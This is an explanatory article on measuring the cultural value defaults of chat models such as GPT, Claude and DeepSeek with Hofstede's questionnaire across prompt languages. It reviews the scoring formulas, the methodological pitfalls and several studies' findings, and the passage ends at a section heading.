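# How the cultural values of chat models change with the language of the prompt, measured on Hofstede's dimensions

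## Hofstede's dimensions and how a chat model is scored on them

Chat models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek answer questions in dozens of languages, and the values their answers express can change with the language of the question. Suppose a woman writes in English that she has been offered a better job in a distant city, her parents want her to stay near them, and she does not know what to do. Another woman sends the same message in Chinese. The first reply might focus on her career and her freedom to choose, and the second on her duties to her parents and ways to win them over, or the two replies might be nearly the same. Neither message names a country or asks about customs, so any leaning in the advice comes from the model and the language of the message. A model's value default is the value position its answers express when the prompt names no country, culture or persona.

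Much of the research on value defaults uses a measure some fifty years older than chat models. Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch researcher of culture, described national cultures by their scores on a few numerical scales, which he called dimensions. Researchers now give a chat model the questionnaire he designed for people, in several languages, and convert its answers into the same kind of scores.

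### Where the dimensions come from

Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its employees in more than 70 countries. Hofstede first used the 40 largest national samples, according to *Frequently asked questions* by The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells training based on his work. In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalled starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires. He was trained as a psychologist and first tried to analyse them person by person. After a long struggle, he turned to the averages of whole countries, and the dimensions are patterns in those averages.

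Studying a single employer let Hofstede compare staff in the same seven occupational categories in every subsidiary, so that the groups differed in little except nationality, as he explained in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013). But it also meant that he used a narrow sample to represent entire nations. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes the sample as mostly well-educated, well-paid, male office workers.

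Individualism (IDV) measures how far a society expects people to look after themselves and their immediate families rather than act as members of a group. A low score indicates a collectivist society, in which people belong from birth to close-knit groups, often extended families, that protect them for life and expect loyalty in return.

Power distance (PDI) is how far people with less power expect and accept that power is shared unequally. A country with very powerful bosses can still score low if their subordinates resent that power.

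Uncertainty avoidance (UAI) measures how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations and how much they prefer rules and predictability. Hofstede linked a high score to intolerance of people with other religions and convictions, and a low score to people with different religions and convictions living side by side.

The other three dimensions matter less in the research on chat models:

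- Masculinity (MAS) is a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success over modesty and care. The Culture Factor has renamed it "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" and kept the scores.
- Long-term orientation (LTO) is how far a society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future.
- Indulgence (IVR, for "indulgence versus restraint") is how far a society lets people act on their desire to enjoy life.

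Long-term orientation and indulgence come from surveys other than the IBM one. Long-term orientation came from a survey that Chinese scholars helped write in the 1980s, and Michael Minkov, a later collaborator of Hofstede's, found indulgence in a different survey.

### From 24 answers to a score

Hofstede issued the Values Survey Module, a set of questions that other researchers could add to their own surveys to repeat the comparison. He revised it several times, and studies of chat models generally use the 2013 version, VSM13. It has 24 questions that count towards the scores, four for each dimension, and six more that cover the respondent's age, sex, schooling, job and nationality. Each scored question has five possible answers, numbered 1 to 5.

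*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reproduces the formulas from Hofstede and Minkov's manual for the questionnaire. The table shows the three formulas that matter most beside their questions, which are shortened from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013). In the formulas, m04 is the group's average answer to question 4, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses separately for each dimension.

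| Dimension | Formula | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| IDV | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C | Importance in an ideal job of: security of employment (4); enough time for personal or home life (1); a job that family and friends respect (9); interesting work (6) |
| PDI | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C | Importance in an ideal job of: a boss who consults you (7); a boss you can respect (2). How often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (20). Whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses (23) |
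| UAI | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C | State of your health (18). How often you feel nervous or tense (15). Whether one can be a good manager without a precise answer to every question (21). Whether employees should never break company rules (24) |

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same three formulas, and Gerlach and Eriksson list the same weights for individualism and power distance. But in the masculinity formula, Masoud and colleagues give a weight of 25 where Luther and Brown give 35, so masculinity scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

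In the questions about an ideal job, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance", so the signs in the formulas can look backwards. A group gets a high IDV score if it cares a lot about free time and interesting work (low numbers, which the formula subtracts) and less about having a secure job or one that the family respects (high numbers, which it adds). The power distance score rises when people care little about being consulted and report that subordinates are often afraid of the boss. The uncertainty avoidance score rises with poor health, frequent nervousness and a belief that rules should never be broken.

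If a model answers all four individualism questions in English with a 2, "very important", both brackets are zero and the score is C. If it gives the same answers in Chinese, except that it rates employment security 1, "of utmost importance", the first bracket becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the score is C − 35.

A one-step change in the answer to one question has moved the individualism score by 35 points. That is more than the 30-point gap between Italy (76) and Japan (46) in *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a table of the original country scores reprinted by the exchange organisation AFS-USA. For uncertainty avoidance, a one-step change in the answer about health or nerves changes the score by 40 points.

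Such large multipliers do little harm with human respondents. An average over a few hundred people rarely moves by a whole step from one country to the next, and the weights stretch small differences until they are visible. A chat model is another matter, because it may give the same answer on every run in English and a different one on every run in Chinese. How far the average moves then depends on how often the researchers asked. Masoud and colleagues averaged five runs, so a one-step change on an individualism question in a single run was worth 7 points. Luther and Brown used twenty, which brings it down to 1.75. (How much models' answers wander between runs and wordings is a problem of its own.)

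Some of the questions also fit a chat model badly. It has no health and doesn't get nervous, yet the questions about health and nervousness carry more weight in the uncertainty avoidance score than the two about managers and rules. Luther and Brown dealt with this by changing "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". A model can answer this version, but its answer is about other people. It could describe the average person as anxious and rule-bound and still give relaxed advice. Masoud and colleagues kept the questionnaire closer to its original form but had to make assumptions about the respondent. They assumed that the respondent had no gender or age and that its nationality matched the language of the prompt, with American for English.

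### Groups, constants and revised scores

The dimensions describe groups, and Geert Hofstede wrote that cultures "are not king-size individuals". In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, Gert Jan Hofstede (2018) asks readers of his father's website to "please, please spread the message" that the module is not a questionnaire for individuals. The dimensions came from comparing countries, and answers that go together across countries need not go together across people within a country. Someone who values free time may also value job security, so adding up that person's four answers does not give an individualism score in Geert Hofstede's sense.

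This matters for chat models in two ways. First, a country's score is a poor guide to an individual user, since many people who write in Chinese will be more individualist than many who write in English. Second, a model is a single system, but researchers have to treat it as a group of respondents. Luther and Brown read the manual as requiring at least 20 respondents per group and at least ten countries, while Gerlach and Eriksson give the recommended sample size as 50. Luther and Brown therefore had each model fill in the questionnaire 20 times per condition. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to 2 to imitate the variety of a population. It is doubtful that this reproduces that variety, because the runs differ by chance, not in upbringing, age and circumstances as people do.

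The constant C causes a different kind of trouble. Hofstede's formulas leave it open. A researcher can choose it so that the scores in a study fall between 0 and 100, or so that a new survey lines up with an old one. Masoud and colleagues did not have the constants behind the published country scores, and without them nobody can place a model on the published scale with confidence. What survives is the difference between two scores from the same study:

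IDV in Chinese − IDV in English = 35 × [(m04 − m01 + m09 − m06) in Chinese − (m04 − m01 + m09 − m06) in English]

The constant C is the same in a model's scores in both languages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A finding that a model scores 20 points lower on individualism in Chinese than in English therefore doesn't depend on C. If the model's score in Chinese is reported as 15 points away from China's, though, that distance would have been different with another C.

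Luther and Brown chose constants that spread their own results over the range from 0 to 100, or centred them on 50, and then added up each model's distances from the published American and Chinese scores. The constants, and therefore the distances, depend on which models were tested. Masoud and colleagues checked only whether a model's scores put the United States, the Arab countries and China in the same order as the published data. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. This method avoids the constants but discards most of the information. Three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so a model that answered at random would get the right order about one time in six.

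In a 2013 article, long before anyone tested chat models this way, Hofstede objected to comparing scores from new samples with his published ones. He was responding to Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who had given an earlier version of the module to 329 Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates and were surprised that the scores did not match his. He replied that students in 2006 and IBM employees around 1970 are not matched samples, so agreement would have been more surprising. New studies, he wrote, usually reproduce the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the scores. A chat model is a much poorer match for those IBM employees than the students were. By his standard, comparing a model's answers in two languages is sound within limits, but comparing its scores with a country's published scores is weak.

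The published scores also change, and understanding how requires some knowledge of the other large source of human data, the World Values Survey (WVS). It began in 1981, is run roughly every five years, and has covered more than 100 countries, with samples that represent each country's adult population. Researchers also use the WVS directly, without a formula or constant, by asking a chat model a WVS question and comparing its reply with the answers of respondents in a given country. The model's cultural fit with that country, which many papers call cultural alignment, is how closely the two agree.

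On 16 October 2023 The Culture Factor replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation. The new individualism scores are based on *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 56 countries. Minkov and another colleague later used World Values Survey data to extend the list to 102 countries. The United States, which scored 91 in the IBM data, dropped steeply, and Japan, which scored 46, rose above it. The Culture Factor gives two possible reasons for the American drop: inequality has grown in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden, and the IBM sample was mostly white, while the new one reflected the census.

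Hofstede's own website kept the old scores. Its page *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* objects that the new scores rank Japan as more individualistic than the United States, which few observers would accept, and that the revised dimension is a different concept under the same name. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) gives some support to the second objection. It reports that the revised version measures conformism, social ascendancy and the exclusion of outsiders, while the old one measured what people wanted from a job. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries but differ over East Asia. Minkov has gone further than The Culture Factor, which still publishes Hofstede's old scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance. He folds power distance into individualism because the two are statistically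 indistinguishable in his data, and would drop uncertainty avoidance because he could not replicate it.

Later work weakens the first point, that the result is counter-intuitive. *Individualism–collectivism*, by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, re-examines the old scores and builds a new index from the WVS and its European sister survey. Harris (2025) gives the main results in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, an announcement for the University of Sussex. Japan and the United States are 2.2 points apart on a 100-point scale. The IBM scores had placed the English-speaking countries of the West 27 points too high on individualism, and East Asia 22 points too low. Minkov is a co-author of this study too, so it is not a fully independent check on the 2023 revision, but its samples are far better than IBM's.

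The conclusion of a study of chat models can therefore depend on which table the researchers downloaded and when. Suppose a model gives more collectivist answers in Japanese than in English. Researchers using the original table would conclude that it had adapted well to its Japanese users, while those using the newer figures would conclude that it had reproduced a stereotype of them.

### Prompt language, named country and model

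A study can vary the model, the prompt language (the language of the user's message) and the country named in the prompt. Naming a country, for example by telling the model to answer like an average person from China, is called cultural prompting and can be done in any language. Luther and Brown varied all three. They put the 24 questions to six models in English and in Simplified Chinese, with no country named, with the United States named and with China named. They ran each of the 36 combinations twenty times, which produced 17,280 answers.

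Only runs whose prompts name no country measure the model's default cultural values. When the prompt names a country, the answers show how the model portrays that country's people, which is closer to a test of knowledge or role-play. A model might give much the same advice in Chinese as in English and still imitate a Chinese respondent fairly well on request. A study that names China in its Chinese prompts and no country in its English ones cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the instruction.

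Treating a language as a stand-in for a country is a simplification, on top of equating a country with a culture. Masoud and colleagues did this when they compared answers in English with scores for the United States and answers in Arabic with scores for "Arab countries". *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put 63 questions from the VSM and the WVS to ten models in 11 languages, is more open about the problem and concedes that equating culture with country is "a gross simplification".

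Countries that share a main language can differ by as much as 60 points on Hofstede's original power distance scale, as Spanish shows. On the scale as reprinted in LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory*, Guatemala scores 95, Mexico 81, Spain 57 and Costa Rica 35. Costa Rica's score is the same as Great Britain's and lower than that of the United States, which scores 40. On the newer WVS-based index of individualism, in a map from the Institute for Futures Studies, Spain scores 65, Mexico 48 and Ecuador 44. A model that scores near Spain when answering in Spanish fits Spain but may be well off for Latin America, where far more Spanish speakers live.

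There is no single human score for a chat model's Arabic answers to match, because the human data are thin and vary between Arab countries. Hofstede's single row for the Arab world rests on 79 IBM employees in the first round of surveys and 62 in the second, drawn from seven countries from Libya to Kuwait. The national samples were so small that he left them out of his 1980 book and pooled them only later. The students in Fischer and Al-Issa's study attended the same university but came from seven Arab societies, and their scores differed by society. Those from Syria scored highest on power distance and those from Egypt lowest, while the Egyptians scored highest on uncertainty avoidance and the Lebanese lowest. On the WVS-based map, Morocco scores 41 for individualism and Egypt 28.

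English is the worst case. On the same map, the United Kingdom scores 69, the United States 62 and Nigeria, where English is the official language, 32. The gap between Nigeria and either of the other two is many times the gap between the United States and Japan. People in places where English is not a native language also write to chat models in English, because they use it at work or because the models handle it best. Calling a model's default values in English "American" therefore assumes where those values come from, which the prompt language alone cannot confirm.

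Some researchers get round this by choosing languages, such as Japanese, that most citizens of one country speak and few people speak elsewhere. The wording of the translations could still affect the scores. The official *VSM 2013* page offers separate versions for Brazil and Portugal, but its Spanish version comes from El Salvador, and the site posts translations that researchers send in "without quality control". If the Spanish phrase for "security of employment" sounds slightly more urgent than the English one, a model's answer could move by one step, and its individualism score by 35 points, without any difference in values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* used translations that first-language speakers had corrected, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

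## Questionnaire studies of languages and models

Chat models answer Hofstede's questionnaire differently in different languages, but the differences only partly resemble those between countries. The fullest evidence comes from *LLMs and Cultural Values* by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté (*Computational Linguistics*, July 2026). In some of the ten models they tested, individualism scores varied with the prompt language much as human scores vary between countries. Uncertainty avoidance scores followed the human pattern in only one or two models, and power distance scores in none. Naming a country in an English prompt had a much more predictable effect than writing in that country's language.

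### Early tests

The first tests used language models that could fill in a missing word but not hold a conversation. As Rigouts Terryn and Bulté recount, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", and had three models choose between "important" and "unimportant" in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages but did not follow the human survey results. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) repeated the experiment with a fourth model and found only weak correlations with the human data.

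Cao and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT Hofstede's questions, naming a country in every prompt. The answers fitted the United States best. For other countries, the fit was generally better when the prompt was also in the local language, but the larger study later contradicted this result.

Masoud and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions in English, Arabic and Chinese without naming a country. For individualism, both models had a Kendall's tau of 0.82, the value for a model that ties two of the three regions and gets the rest of the order right. For power distance, GPT-3.5 scored −0.33 and GPT-4 scored −0.82, so GPT-4 had the order almost backwards. For uncertainty avoidance, GPT-3.5 scored −0.82 and GPT-4 scored 0.33. Three regions are too few to support firm conclusions, but the contrast between individualism and power distance also appeared in the larger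 study.

Zhong, Yun and Sun also found in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) that the same model could express different values in Chinese and in English. In their results, the small, medium and large versions of Meta's Llama 2 differed more from one another than Llama 2 did from Mixtral, another company's model.

### Scores in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large from France, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen from China. They used the 24 scored questions of the VSM13 and 39 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered each question twelve times in every combination of eleven languages and four versions, for a total of 332,640 answers. They collected the answers in late 2024 and April 2025,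 so the models were already old when the article came out.

They paired each language with one country, for example Dutch with the Netherlands and English with the United States. The four versions of a prompt differed in what they asked the model to be:

- Nothing, just the question in the local language.
- A human ("reply from the perspective of a human"), in the local language.
- A person of a given nationality, in the local language.
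- A person of a given nationality, in English.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté dropped the first version from most of their analysis because the models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as an AI. Their results for language alone therefore come from the second version, which asks the model to answer as a human. That request is a kind of persona, but it names no culture, so the answers are close to a value default.

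They rescaled every score to run from −1, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest. The table gives the ten models' average scores when only the language changed, beside Hofstede's scores for people in the paired country. The two scales have different zero points, so a model's score can be compared with other model scores in its column but not directly with the human score beside it.

| Prompt language (country) | IDV, models | IDV, people | PDI, models | PDI, people | UAI, models | UAI, people |
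|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (United States) | 0.30 | 91 | 0.06 | 40 | −0.41 | 46 |
| Dutch (Netherlands) | 0.33 | 80 | 0.09 | 38 | −0.25 | 53 |
| German (Germany) | 0.29 | 67 | 0.12 | 35 | −0.35 | 65 |
| Hindi (India) | 0.29 | 48 | 0.19 | 77 | −0.35 | 40 |
| Japanese (Japan) | 0.21 | 46 | 0.21 | 54 | −0.26 | 92 |
| Farsi (Iran) | 0.20 | 41 | 0.06 | 58 | −0.19 | 59 |
| Russian (Russia) | 0.29 | 39 | 0.09 | 93 | −0.44 | 95 |
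| Arabic (Arab countries) | 0.22 | 38 | 0.13 | 80 | −0.36 | 68 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.26 | 38 | 0.07 | 69 | −0.23 | 76 |
| Turkish (Turkey) | 0.23 | 37 | −0.03 | 66 | −0.19 | 85 |
| Chinese (China) | 0.19 | 20 | 0.00 | 80 | −0.44 | 30 |

The languages are in roughly the right order for individualism, with Dutch and English at the top and Chinese at the bottom, although the models score as high in Hindi and Russian as in German. The low score in Japanese matches Hofstede's original figures, which the table uses, but not the newer index built from the World Values Survey.

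On power distance, the models score lower in Chinese than in almost any other language, although China has one of the highest human scores. On uncertainty avoidance, Russians have the highest human score of the eleven groups, but the models' score in Russian is tied with their score in Chinese for the lowest, at −0.44. When prompted in English to answer as a Russian person would, the models scored −0.09, the highest of the eleven. So the models can give the answers expected of Russians, but prompting them in Russian does not produce those answers.

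Converted back into the questionnaire's own points, the models' individualism scores span about 34 points from the lowest language to the highest, compared with 71 points for people across countries. The span is about 58 points for both models and people on power distance, and about 65 for both on uncertainty avoidance. Changing the language thus shifts the models' power distance and uncertainty avoidance scores about as much as changing the country shifts people's, but the models' scores do not match those of the corresponding countries.

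The answers to individual questions may help explain why. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured how much the answers to each question varied across the eleven countries, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an uncertainty avoidance question on whether someone can be a good manager without a precise answer to everything, this ratio was 0.49 when only the language changed and 0.11 when the prompts were in English and named the countries. Answers to three of the four power distance questions also varied two to three times as much between languages as between countries named in English. Answers to the individualism questions, taken together, varied equally in both cases.

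Translation is a likely cause. If a model gives much the same answer for a Turk, a German and a Brazilian in English, but very different answers in Turkish, German and Portuguese, the wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found discrepancies in wording between the official World Values Survey translations, which they left unchanged. The English survey asks about "having casual sex", the German version about fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage.

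### Correlations with human scores

To test the match more formally, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated each model's eleven scores on a dimension with the eleven human scores. A correlation of 1 means the model's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the human scores, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. The table shows the average correlations over the ten models.

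| Prompt | IDV | PDI | UAI | All six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

With only eleven countries, two unrelated sets of scores will often correlate by chance. A single correlation has to reach about 0.60, positive or negative, before the probability of getting one that large by chance falls below 5%. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran no significance tests, but their figures can be compared with this threshold.

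Ten models and six dimensions give 60 correlations for language alone, of which about three would pass the threshold by chance. Seven are 0.61 or higher, and two are −0.66 or lower. Four of the seven are for individualism, and none is for power distance, where the highest correlation for any model is 0.17. For uncertainty avoidance, the correlation is 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.60, right at the threshold, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

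The figure for individualism averages 0.36 but varies widely between models. GPT-4o reaches 0.79, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.74, and both Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 0.62. DeepSeek-V3 (0.42), GPT-4 (0.39), Llama 3.1 (0.31) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.23) fall short of the threshold. Qwen (−0.25) and Mistral Large (−0.31) show a slight tendency in the opposite direction to the one expected, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only about four of these ten models, then, become more collectivist in the languages of collectivist countries.

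Averaging the models before correlating gives a better result. The ten-model individualism scores in the first table correlate with the human scores at about 0.75, well above the threshold, probably because the models share a weak tendency in the human direction and their individual differences cancel out in the average. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for uncertainty avoidance and roughly zero for power distance, so the models have no shared tendency in power distance.

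Even for individualism, the correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a model whose score hardly moved between languages could still reach 0.79 if the small movements were in the right order. It is also unclear which formula is correct. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté print a weight of 25 for the second half of the individualism score, which compares a job that family and friends respect with interesting work, but Masoud and colleagues and Luther and Brown print 35. The smaller weight gives less influence to the only one of the four questions that mentions family and friends, and nobody has published the correlations with the other weight.

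Naming a country in English raised the individualism correlation to 0.78 on average, with nine of the ten models near or above 0.74. It also raised the power distance correlation from −0.04 to 0.62. More surprisingly, naming the country in its own language gave lower correlations than naming it in English on all three dimensions in the table. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté suggest that the models store their comparative knowledge of cultures mainly in English. A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that translation adds noise, because the English prompts differ only in the name of the country while the others also differ in wording.

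On some questions, models prompted in a country's language answer recognisably like people there, even when the prompt doesn't name the country. On the World Values Survey's question about the importance of religion, where 1 means very important and 4 not at all important, the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, compared with human averages of 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. Across the eleven languages, the models' answers to this question correlated with the human ones at 0.55 on average. DeepSeek-V3, however, rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00). Averaged over all the survey questions suitable for this test, the correlation was 0.23 for language alone and 0.44 for English prompts that named the country.

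### The pull towards four countries

Across prompt languages, a model's answers to one question can put countries in the right order even if its answers as a whole resemble those of the same country in every language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore also compared whole sets of answers. They took 23 questions from the World Values Survey and correlated a model's answers in one language with the average answers of people in each of the eleven countries. They could not compare scores on Hofstede's dimensions in this way, because each dimension has its own unknown constant.

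Whatever the language of the prompt, the answers were most like those of people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. When the prompt named no country, the average correlation with each of these four countries was between 0.68 and 0.75. Brazil came next at 0.35, and India was last at 0.10.

When prompted in Hindi, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.25 with those of Indians, 0.42 with those of Chinese people and 0.70 with those of Americans. In Chinese, the figures were 0.38 for China and 0.81 for Germany. Prompting in a country's language raised the correlation with that country by an average of 0.08 compared with the other languages, although Russian prompts lowered the correlation with Russia by 0.10. Naming the country raised the correlation with it by 0.16 in either language, still far too little to close the gap.

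Japan is the only non-Western country of the four, but Japanese people's answers to these 23 questions are close to those of Germans. All four countries are rich and secular, and their people tend to value self-expression over economic and physical security. The choice of questions increases this similarity. Ten of the 23 ask how justifiable something is, such as divorce, abortion or casual sex, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté picked these ten because countries disagree strongly about them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.71 on average, against 4.64 for people in the countries where the question was asked. With different questions, about work or savings for example, the models' answers might have been less close to those of these four countries, or closest to those of a different group.

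The pull shows that the models are socially liberal in every language, which differs from being individualist in Hofstede's sense. It agrees with an earlier study that used English prompts. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the answers of five OpenAI models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The newer results extend this finding to ten other languages and to models from France and China.

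Uneven training data probably explains only part of the pull. Meta officially fine-tuned Llama 3.1 for just four of the eleven languages (English, German, Hindi and Portuguese), yet the model's answers fit the Netherlands and Japan much better than India or Brazil.

The models' answers about Japan also show that an answer can sound local without being accurate. Only 25% of Japanese respondents include hard work among the most important qualities to teach children, the lowest share of the eleven countries. The models chose it 51% of the time when prompted in Japanese, and 73% of the time when an English prompt asked for the answers of a Japanese person. Naming the country moved the answers a long way towards the foreign stereotype of Japan, while prompting in Japanese moved them only slightly.

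### English and Chinese in GPT and DeepSeek models

Luther and Brown used only two languages, but three of their six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) are from 2025 and newer than any in the eleven-language study. Prompts that named no country told the model that it was an average person answering a survey. Luther and Brown called a model's alignment with a country strong if its scores were a total of up to 90 points away from the country's published scores, and soft if the total was up to 120.

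The first three columns of figures below show how much each score changed when the prompt switched from English to Chinese and named no country. The constants cancel out in these columns but not in the distances. The last row gives the difference in scores between people in the United States and people in China. All figures are rounded.

| Model | IDV | PDI | UAI | Distance from US, English → Chinese | Distance from China, English → Chinese |
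|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −9 | −58 | +35 | 192 → 185 | 128 → 228 |
| GPT-4o | +33 | +29 | −6 | 87 → 137 | 216 → 186 |
| GPT-4.1 | −26 | +82 | +24 | 155 → 183 | 240 → 89 |
| GPT-5 | −4 | −12 | +4 | 77 → 99 | 223 → 213 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7 | +7 | 0 | 69 → 120 | 299 → 234 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −40 | −13 | +23 | 76 → 145 | 245 → 196 |
| People, US → China | −71 | +40 | −16 | | |

Measured by distance, five of the six models moved closer to China when prompted in Chinese, but only GPT-4.1 ended up closer to China than to the United States. The sixth model, GPT-4, was nearer to China when prompted in English and moved 100 points away from it with Chinese prompts.

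On the separate dimensions, only eight of the 18 changes in the table go in the same direction as the human difference, about as many as would be expected by chance. Individualism has the most matches, with four out of six, and uncertainty avoidance the fewest, with one. Much of the movement towards China came from long-term orientation, which the table leaves out. DeepSeek-V3's score on it rose by 65 points in Chinese and GPT-4o's by 39, which accounts for most or all of these two models' movement towards China. Both models also became more individualist in Chinese.

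The result for GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the eleven-language study, in which its individualism scores tracked the human ones better than any other model's. The United States and China are the extremes of the human scale, so a model that reverses them should not reach 0.79. Either result could be an accident of the method, because the two teams used different instructions, formulas and settings for randomness, and moving the answer to one question by one step changes the score by slightly more than 33 points.

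A second paper by Luther and Brown, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), helps to separate real changes from noise. They put the same questions to eight models in English only, with 50 runs per condition instead of the first paper's 20. For the five models in both papers, the English scores when the prompt named no country differ by at most 11 points for individualism, 22 for power distance and 4 for uncertainty avoidance, once the constants are removed.

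Compared with those figures, the drops in individualism for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are too large to be noise. So are the changes in power distance for GPT-4 (58 points) and GPT-4.1 (82 points), which go in opposite directions. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model in the study, gave practically the same answers in Chinese as in English on these three dimensions, with all its changes within or close to the noise.

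When an English prompt told GPT-5 to answer as an average person from China, its individualism score fell by 91 points, compared with 4 when only the language changed. The 91-point drop is larger than the human difference of 71. Over all six models, switching from English to Chinese cut the total distance from China by 15%, naming China in English cut it by 30%, and doing both cut it by 22%. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, a different team using mostly different models, found the same ranking.

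### Models and their countries of origin

Neither study found evidence that Chinese companies' models default to Chinese values. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen and the French Mistral Large did not stand out from the American models. In Luther and Brown's second paper, the two DeepSeek models were further from China's scores than any of the other six models.

That paper covers DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. Besides the prompts without a country, it has versions that name China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. With no country named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States:

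| Model | Closest country | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 68 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 |
| Mistral Large | Japan | 179 |

The odd match between two American models and Iran is probably a result of the method. Luther and Brown chose their constants so that the middle of each range of scores fell at 50. Iran's human scores are between 40 and 59 on five of the six dimensions, so a model with middling answers will score close to Iran whatever its values are. A respondent who scored exactly 50 on every dimension would be 79 points from Iran and 70 from India, both "strong alignments" by Luther and Brown's definition. The same respondent would be 109 points from the United States, 141 from Japan and 159 from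 China.

GPT-4 is further from Iran than the imaginary respondent with no leaning is. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 are about as far from the United States as that respondent, so their "soft alignment" with the United States means little. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are clearly closer. China's extreme scores explain part of every model's distance from it, but the DeepSeek models, at 258 and 314 points, are much further away than those scores can account for.

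Llama 3.1's closeness to Iran is fragile for another reason. Each of its six scores differs from the constant by an amount that whole steps on the answer scale would produce. This would happen if the model gave the same 24 answers in all 50 runs, and the 50 "respondents" would then be one respondent counted 50 times. If its answer to one individualism question were one step lower, its distance from Iran would rise from 68 to about 101.

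The American lean of the DeepSeek models also depends partly on the choice of human scores. Luther and Brown used Hofstede's original score of 91 for American individualism. In their first paper, DeepSeek-V3 scored 95.5 on individualism in English and was 69 points from the United States overall. If the American score were 62, as on the map based on the World Values Survey, the overall distance would be 98 and the alignment would be soft instead of strong.

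Even when the prompts named France, the answers of all eight models were closer to the American scores than to the French ones, by 72 points on average. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did not include France, but they saw something similar with other countries. Naming a country changed the answers but did not overcome the tendency towards the American scores.

A total distance can also hide a large difference on the dimension a user cares about. Claude Opus 4 is closest to the United States overall, yet it scores only 26 on individualism, near China's 20 and far from the American 91. Its low power distance and high indulgence scores offset that difference. On this questionnaire, the choice of model can also matter more than the choice between English and Chinese. Among the eight models, all answering in English with no country named, individualism ranges from 7 for Mistral Large to 104 for DeepSeek-V3.1,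 a gap of 97 points. The largest change Luther and Brown found when a model went from English to Chinese was 40 points.

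## Studies of advice, scenarios and debate statements

Even a reliable score on Hofstede's questionnaire might be a poor guide to a model's advice, because people rarely ask chat models the kind of question it contains. They are more likely to ask whether to contradict their boss than how important it is to have a boss they can respect. Since 2023, several teams have tested models on dilemmas and debates instead. Jeripity Venkata argues in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) that a model may also recognise a values survey and tailor its answers to it.

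Advice is harder to score than a questionnaire, whose answers are already numbers. Someone has to decide, for example, whether three paragraphs about an unhappy marriage are individualist. Researchers have either made the model choose between two options or used other models to interpret its responses, and both methods introduce their own errors.

### Choosing between two options

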